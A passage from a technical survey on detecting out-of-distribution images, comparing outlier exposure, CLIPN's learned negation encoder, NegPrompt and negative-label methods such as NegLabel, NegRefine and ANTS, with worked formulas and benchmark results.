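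The drop in accuracy varies. In the tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, only energy fine-tuning lowered accuracy noticeably. When Li, Lu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, detection improved on most sets of unknown objects, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on noisy, blurred or otherwise altered pictures of familiar objects. In tests on birds by Shinohara and colleagues, adding a loss term that made the outputs for blended images more consistent reduced FPR95 from 3.5% to 0.4% but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 79.6%. Accuracy is therefore worth measuring on degraded pictures of known classes as well as on clean ones.

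*AOE* (2026) also argues against training the network to give outliers equal probabilities for every class, as outlier exposure does, because this shrinks the gaps between logits too much and makes known and unknown images harder to separate. It instead trains on a softened version of the network's own prediction for each outlier, so a lynx can still get a higher probability for "cat" than for "car". The benefit shrinks when the outliers have little in common with the known classes. The objection applies less directly to one-vs-all training, because labelling outliers "no" for every head requires low logits but not equal ones.

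Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use features instead of logits. They learn one small set of feature directions that describes known images well and another that describes outliers well, while adjusting the backbone to keep the two apart. An image's score is the error in reconstructing its features from the outlier directions minus the error from the known-class directions. They report better detection than recent methods with little added overhead. This approach could separate images whose features would otherwise overlap, but it learns the outlier directions only from the outliers in the training set.

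## Negative probabilities from text prompts in image-text models

One-vs-all heads use labelled pictures of other classes to learn to estimate the probability that a picture does not show, for example, a cat. Image-text models can also estimate this probability by comparing the picture with a text that means "no cat".

CLIP, the best-known image-text model, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, you compare its numbers with those of texts such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and choose the most similar text.

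The similarity divided by a temperature τ works like a logit, so MSP, the highest logit and the energy score all apply to CLIP. The usual baseline is MCM (maximum concept matching), which is MSP with a temperature suited to CLIP's similarities.

### Training an encoder for "no"

Ordinary CLIP handles negation badly. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared pictures of dogs with texts about a dog, a cat, no dog and no cat, and found that the four sets of similarities overlapped heavily. The paper's model, CLIPN, adds a second text encoder that learns what negated texts mean.

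1. The "no" encoder starts as a copy of CLIP's text encoder. The image encoder and the original text encoder stay fixed.
2. Each caption gets a negated version, such as "a photo without a dog on a beach". In the main version of CLIPN, learned vectors replace the negating words.
3. For image i and caption j, let s_ij be the image's similarity to the caption and s'_ij its similarity to the negated caption. The probability that the negated caption is the better match is

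p_no = exp(s'_ij/τ) / (exp(s_ij/τ) + exp(s'_ij/τ))

4. Training pushes p_no towards 0 for an image's own caption and towards 1 for every other caption in the batch.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(s'_ij/τ) gives p_no = 1/(1 + exp(z)), with z = (s_ij − s'_ij)/τ. This is the formula for a negative probability, and the logit is the gap between the "yes" and "no" similarities. The loss for a batch of N images is also a form of one-vs-all loss, with captions in place of classes:

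L = −(1/N) Σ_i log(1 − p_no(i,i)) − (1/(N(N − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} log p_no(i,j)

The "no" encoder trained for ten passes over CC3M, about three million captioned web images, in batches of 2,048. The loss averages matching and mismatched pairs separately, so each matching pair counts 2,047 times as much as each mismatched pair. As with reweighted heads, p_no therefore doesn't reflect how rare a class is. Some training labels are also wrong. If two pictures in a batch both show dogs, the loss treats "no dog" as correct for each picture when it is paired with the other's caption.

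A second loss pushes the embeddings of each caption and its negated version apart. For each pair, the loss is 2 minus the distance between the embeddings, and these values are averaged over all pairs. Because the embeddings have length 1, the loss reaches zero when the two in each pair point in opposite directions. Adding this loss raised the AUROC by 0.014 to 0.025 on four sets of unknown images.

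### Two rules for rejecting an image

After training, CLIPN needs only the names of the known classes. The original text encoder gives each class a softmax probability, softmax_k, and the "no" encoder gives it a negative probability, p_no, written here as n_k.

The "competing-to-win" rule checks only the class k* with the highest softmax probability:

confidence = 1 − n_k*, and the image is unknown if n_k* > 0.5

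The "agreeing-to-differ" rule creates an unknown class from all the known ones. Its probability is

u = 1 − Σ_k (1 − n_k) × softmax_k

and the image is unknown if u is greater than every softmax_k. Because the softmax probabilities add up to one, u equals Σ_k softmax_k × n_k. It is an average of the negative probabilities that gives most weight to the likeliest classes.

Suppose CLIP narrowly mistakes a picture of a dog for a cat.

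| Class | Softmax probability | Negative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Dog | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Car | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Competing-to-win checks the negative probability for cat, which is 0.60, and rejects a familiar picture. If the softmax probabilities of cat and dog were swapped, it would check dog instead and accept the picture, and its confidence would rise from 0.40 to 0.90. The rule fails when two classes have close softmax probabilities because a tiny difference between them determines which negative probability it uses.

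Agreeing-to-differ gives u = 0.48 × 0.60 + 0.47 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.38. That is below 0.48, so the rule accepts the picture, but the label is still wrong. Swapping the softmax probabilities 0.48 and 0.47 changes u by only 0.005.

The second rule can wrongly accept an unknown image when the highest softmax probability is close to 1. For image C, the unknown picture from the earlier examples, u is 0.982, slightly below the softmax probability of 0.987 for cat, so the rule accepts the picture even though every head rejects it. Comparing u with softmax_k × (1 − n_k), which is 0.018 for cat, would fix this, as would setting a threshold on u with held-out images. The problem doesn't affect the AUROC and FPR95 figures below because they use the confidence 1 − u.

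### CLIPN against softmax scores

The table gives results for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, averaged over unknown pictures from iNaturalist, Textures, and two collections of scenes, SUN and Places.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.747 | 76.2% |
| Energy | 0.885 | 54.8% |
| Highest logit | 0.888 | 52.5% |
| MCM | 0.908 | 42.7% |
| CLIPN, competing-to-win | 0.864 | 38.6% |
| CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ | 0.931 | 31.1% |

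Agreeing-to-differ beats every softmax-style score here, while competing-to-win has a lower AUROC than three of them. Wang, Li and colleagues ran MSP, energy and the highest logit themselves but copied the MCM figures from the MCM paper, so different versions of CLIP could explain part of the gap between MCM and CLIPN.

CLIPN also helped on a near-OOD test with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones. Agreeing-to-differ had an AUROC of 0.881 and an FPR95 of 48.0%, compared with 0.852 and 57.6% for the highest logit. CLIPN adds negligible computation per image because the text embeddings for a fixed list of classes need computing only once.

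### Learning "no" prompts from known images

NegPrompt learns its negative prompts from pictures of the known classes and leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. In *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) used 16 labelled pictures per class. They first learned a positive prompt, a set of vectors that replaces "a photo of a". They then froze it and learned two negative prompts. Each prompt is a template that works with any class name.

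The method trains the negative prompts with three losses. The first makes a known picture equally similar to all the negative texts, the second keeps each negative text near the positive text for its class, and the third keeps the two negative texts for a class different from each other. The first loss is meant to push negative texts away from known pictures, but as written it uses a softmax over the negative texts alone. That softmax doesn't change when all the similarities rise or fall by the same amount, so the loss can make them equal without making them low.

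NegPrompt computes a softmax over all positive and negative texts and uses the highest probability of any positive text as the confidence score. Unlike CLIPN, it therefore doesn't produce a separate negative probability for each class.

On the same four unknown sets, Li, Pang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.948 and an FPR95 of 23.0% for NegPrompt, compared with 0.931 and 31.1% for CLIPN. Training on pictures from only a tenth of the classes still gave 0.938 and 25.9%, which suggests that the templates transfer to new class names. They also split ImageNet into known and unknown classes in four ways, such as hunting dogs against other four-legged animals. Across these splits, NegPrompt's average FPR95 was 8.2%, compared with 13.5% for CLIPN and 11.6% for the highest logit.

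It is unclear how reliable NegPrompt's lead over CLIPN is. *ANTS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.906 and an FPR95 of 37.3% for NegPrompt on the same four sets, which is worse than CLIPN, and does not explain the difference. NegPrompt also used labelled images of the known classes, which CLIPN did not.

### Adding the names of other things

Negative-label methods add names such as "teapot" to the class list and check whether one of them fits the picture better than the known names do. Despite their name, they don't estimate "not a cat" and "not a dog" separately, so they give no negative-probability margin.

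NegLabel, from Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, takes its names from WordNet, a large database of English words. It measures how far each noun and adjective lies from the known class names in CLIP's text space and keeps the 10,000 most distant. The confidence score is

S = Σ_known exp(s/τ) / (Σ_known exp(s/τ) + Σ_added exp(s/τ))

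where s is the picture's similarity to each name. If E_known and E_added are the energy scores of the two lists, this equals 1/(1 + exp(E_added − E_known)). The score thus compares two energies, whereas the p_unknown of one-vs-all heads compares one energy with a fixed zero.

A long list of added names can lower S even when an image matches a known class well. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.20 to each of 10,000 added names, and τ is 0.01. If we ignore the other known classes, S is only 0.69. NegLabel therefore splits the names into 100 groups, computes S for each group and averages the results, which gives 0.995. Grouping reduced the average FPR95 from 28.2% to 25.4% on the four unknown sets, and the AUROC was 0.942. Choosing the names at random instead of by distance raised the FPR95 to 34.7%.

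### Repairing the word list

Distance from the known class names does not reliably show whether a word is a true negative. In *NegRefine*, Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025) found "african daisy" on the negative list although "daisy" was a known class. Photographs of beaches matched "costa rica", and a picture of a bee on a flower matched the flower's name. Such negative labels make a detector reject pictures of known classes.

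NegRefine uses a language model to remove proper nouns and subcategories of known classes from the negative labels. When a picture matches several names, it also compares the picture with text that combines them. For example, a picture of a bee had a similarity of 0.319 to "tickseed sunflower" and 0.344 to "bee and tickseed sunflower". The increase is evidence that the bee belongs in the description.

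Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, correct the score instead of editing the list. They treat the word database as a mixture in which a share π of the words fit a known class. The average of exp(s/τ) over the true negatives is then

(average over all words − π × average over fitting words) / (1 − π)

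They imitate the fitting words by adding slight noise to the embeddings of the known names, and set π to 0.5 without measuring it. On the same four sets, FPR95 fell from NegLabel's 25.4% to 22.4%, but AUROC rose only from 0.942 to 0.945.

ANTS builds its list of negative texts while the detector is in use. It keeps recent pictures that NegLabel scores as likely unknown and uses a model that accepts images to describe them in short sentences, such as "A boat on water under a cloudy sky," which become negative texts. For near-OOD pictures, it finds the known classes that CLIP has recently predicted most often and uses the same model to name things that look similar. It then weights the two kinds of text according to the pictures it has kept. TINS, a 2026 method that also adapts during use, starts with words that are far from the known pictures rather than far from the known class names.

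### Which approach leads

Of the methods covered here, ANTS has the best published results on the standard ImageNet tests. The next table uses the near-OOD and far-OOD sets from OpenOOD. EOE uses a language model to list plausible unknown classes in advance, while AdaNeg stores images that probably belong to unknown classes during use and compares new images with them.

| Method | AUROC, near | FPR95, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, far |
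|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.601 | 79.0% | 0.848 | 68.5% |
| EOE | 0.669 | 82.9% | 0.891 | 46.7% |
| NegLabel | 0.769 | 68.2% | 0.933 | 27.3% |
| AdaNeg | 0.767 | 67.5% | 0.964 | 17.3% |
| ANTS | 0.822 | 61.0% | 0.965 | 15.4% |

The near-OOD gain is substantial, but ANTS still accepts 61% of near-OOD images as in-distribution. On far-OOD sets, its AUROC is almost the same as AdaNeg's. Zhu and colleagues report an average time of 2.84 milliseconds per image, against 2.61 for NegLabel, though the second model also needs memory. ANTS must find unknown images to describe, which could be difficult where they are very rare.

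On the older four sets, ANTS reached an AUROC of 0.978 and an FPR95 of 11.2%, but these figures are less convincing because the sets include pictures of known classes. In a hand-checked sample that Ansari and colleagues cite, 59.5% of the Places pictures showed an ImageNet class. ANTS accepts only 20% of the Places pictures, so if the sample is representative, it must reject at least about two thirds of those that show a known class. The benchmark counts these rejections as correct.

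Ansari and colleagues retested several methods on cleaner sets, including NINCO. This is the most useful comparison of CLIPN's learned "no" with negative labels.

| Method | AUROC, four cleaner sets | FPR95, four cleaner sets | AUROC, NINCO | FPR95, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.860 | 52.6% | 0.743 | 79.3% |
| CLIPN | 0.886 | 39.4% | 0.787 | 66.5% |
| NegLabel | 0.893 | 35.1% | 0.773 | 68.7% |
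| NegRefine | 0.918 | 30.1% | 0.819 | 62.0% |

CLIPN does slightly better than NegLabel on NINCO, whose images resemble the known classes more than iNaturalist's do. This makes sense because NegLabel avoids words close to the known class names. NegRefine, which also uses negative labels, beats both, so negative labels now outperform learned "no" prompts on ImageNet, although nobody seems to have tested a recent "no" encoder as carefully.

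A classifier trained on labelled images can still do much better. Rozumnyi and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO with EVA02-L, a large network trained on ImageNet labels, using a score based on distances between features. Although that network is bigger than the CLIP model in the tables, and they chose the best of 21 scores for each test set, the gap is a good reason not to replace a strong trained classifier with CLIP just to detect unknown images.

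The ranking may also change with the known classes. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven scores on 17 sets of known classes. NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points better than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points worse on handwritten digits. NegLabel picked nearly the same words for every set, with at least 89.5% overlap with its ImageNet list. Every score had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set.

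They trace part of the problem to the level shared by all the logits. MCM, like any softmax score, discards this level. On a set of bird species, MCM's FPR95 was 23%, against 2% for the highest logit. On ImageNet, the gap between the best match and the average match was more useful. Their remedy converts the original score, the level and this gap into percentiles among known pictures, then uses the lowest of the three. It needs no unknown pictures, and it reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%.

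### What "unknown" means to a pretrained model

A teapot is an unknown class for a one-vs-all network trained only on images of cats, dogs and cars. CLIP, however, was probably trained on thousands of captioned images of teapots. For CLIP, "unknown" means only that the user's list of class names doesn't include the class, so adding "teapot" to the list makes it known without changing the model.

Image-text models have an advantage similar to that of training on outlier data. CLIPN learned "no" from millions of captions that may mention many of the objects in its tests, and NegLabel works only if CLIP can connect a picture with one of the added words. Their results therefore mostly measure how well a model recognises familiar things outside the list of known classes.

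Rozumnyi and colleagues ran NegLabel's score on 655 mislabelled ImageNet pictures. They used eight image-text models and different lists of added names to separate the effect of recognition from the effect of word choice.

| Added names | Average FPR95 | Best model's FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet words | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Close relatives of each class, from a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the unknown objects | 13.8% | 6.0% |

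The last row shows that the models could recognise most of these objects and that the missing names caused most of the errors. It isn't a usable detector, because nobody has the correct names in advance. But someone who can guess what will turn up, such as neighbouring species in a wildlife survey, should add those names first.

A newly discovered species or a new kind of product is harder to handle, because the captions may have included neither its name nor its appearance. The usual benchmarks don't test this, since they consist largely of ordinary objects, scenes and species. Specialised images pose a related problem even when their classes aren't new. De la Jara and colleagues found that satellite pictures matched none of their class names clearly, so MCM performed close to chance. Wang, Li and colleagues say it is uncertain whether CLIPN is effective on medical and satellite images.
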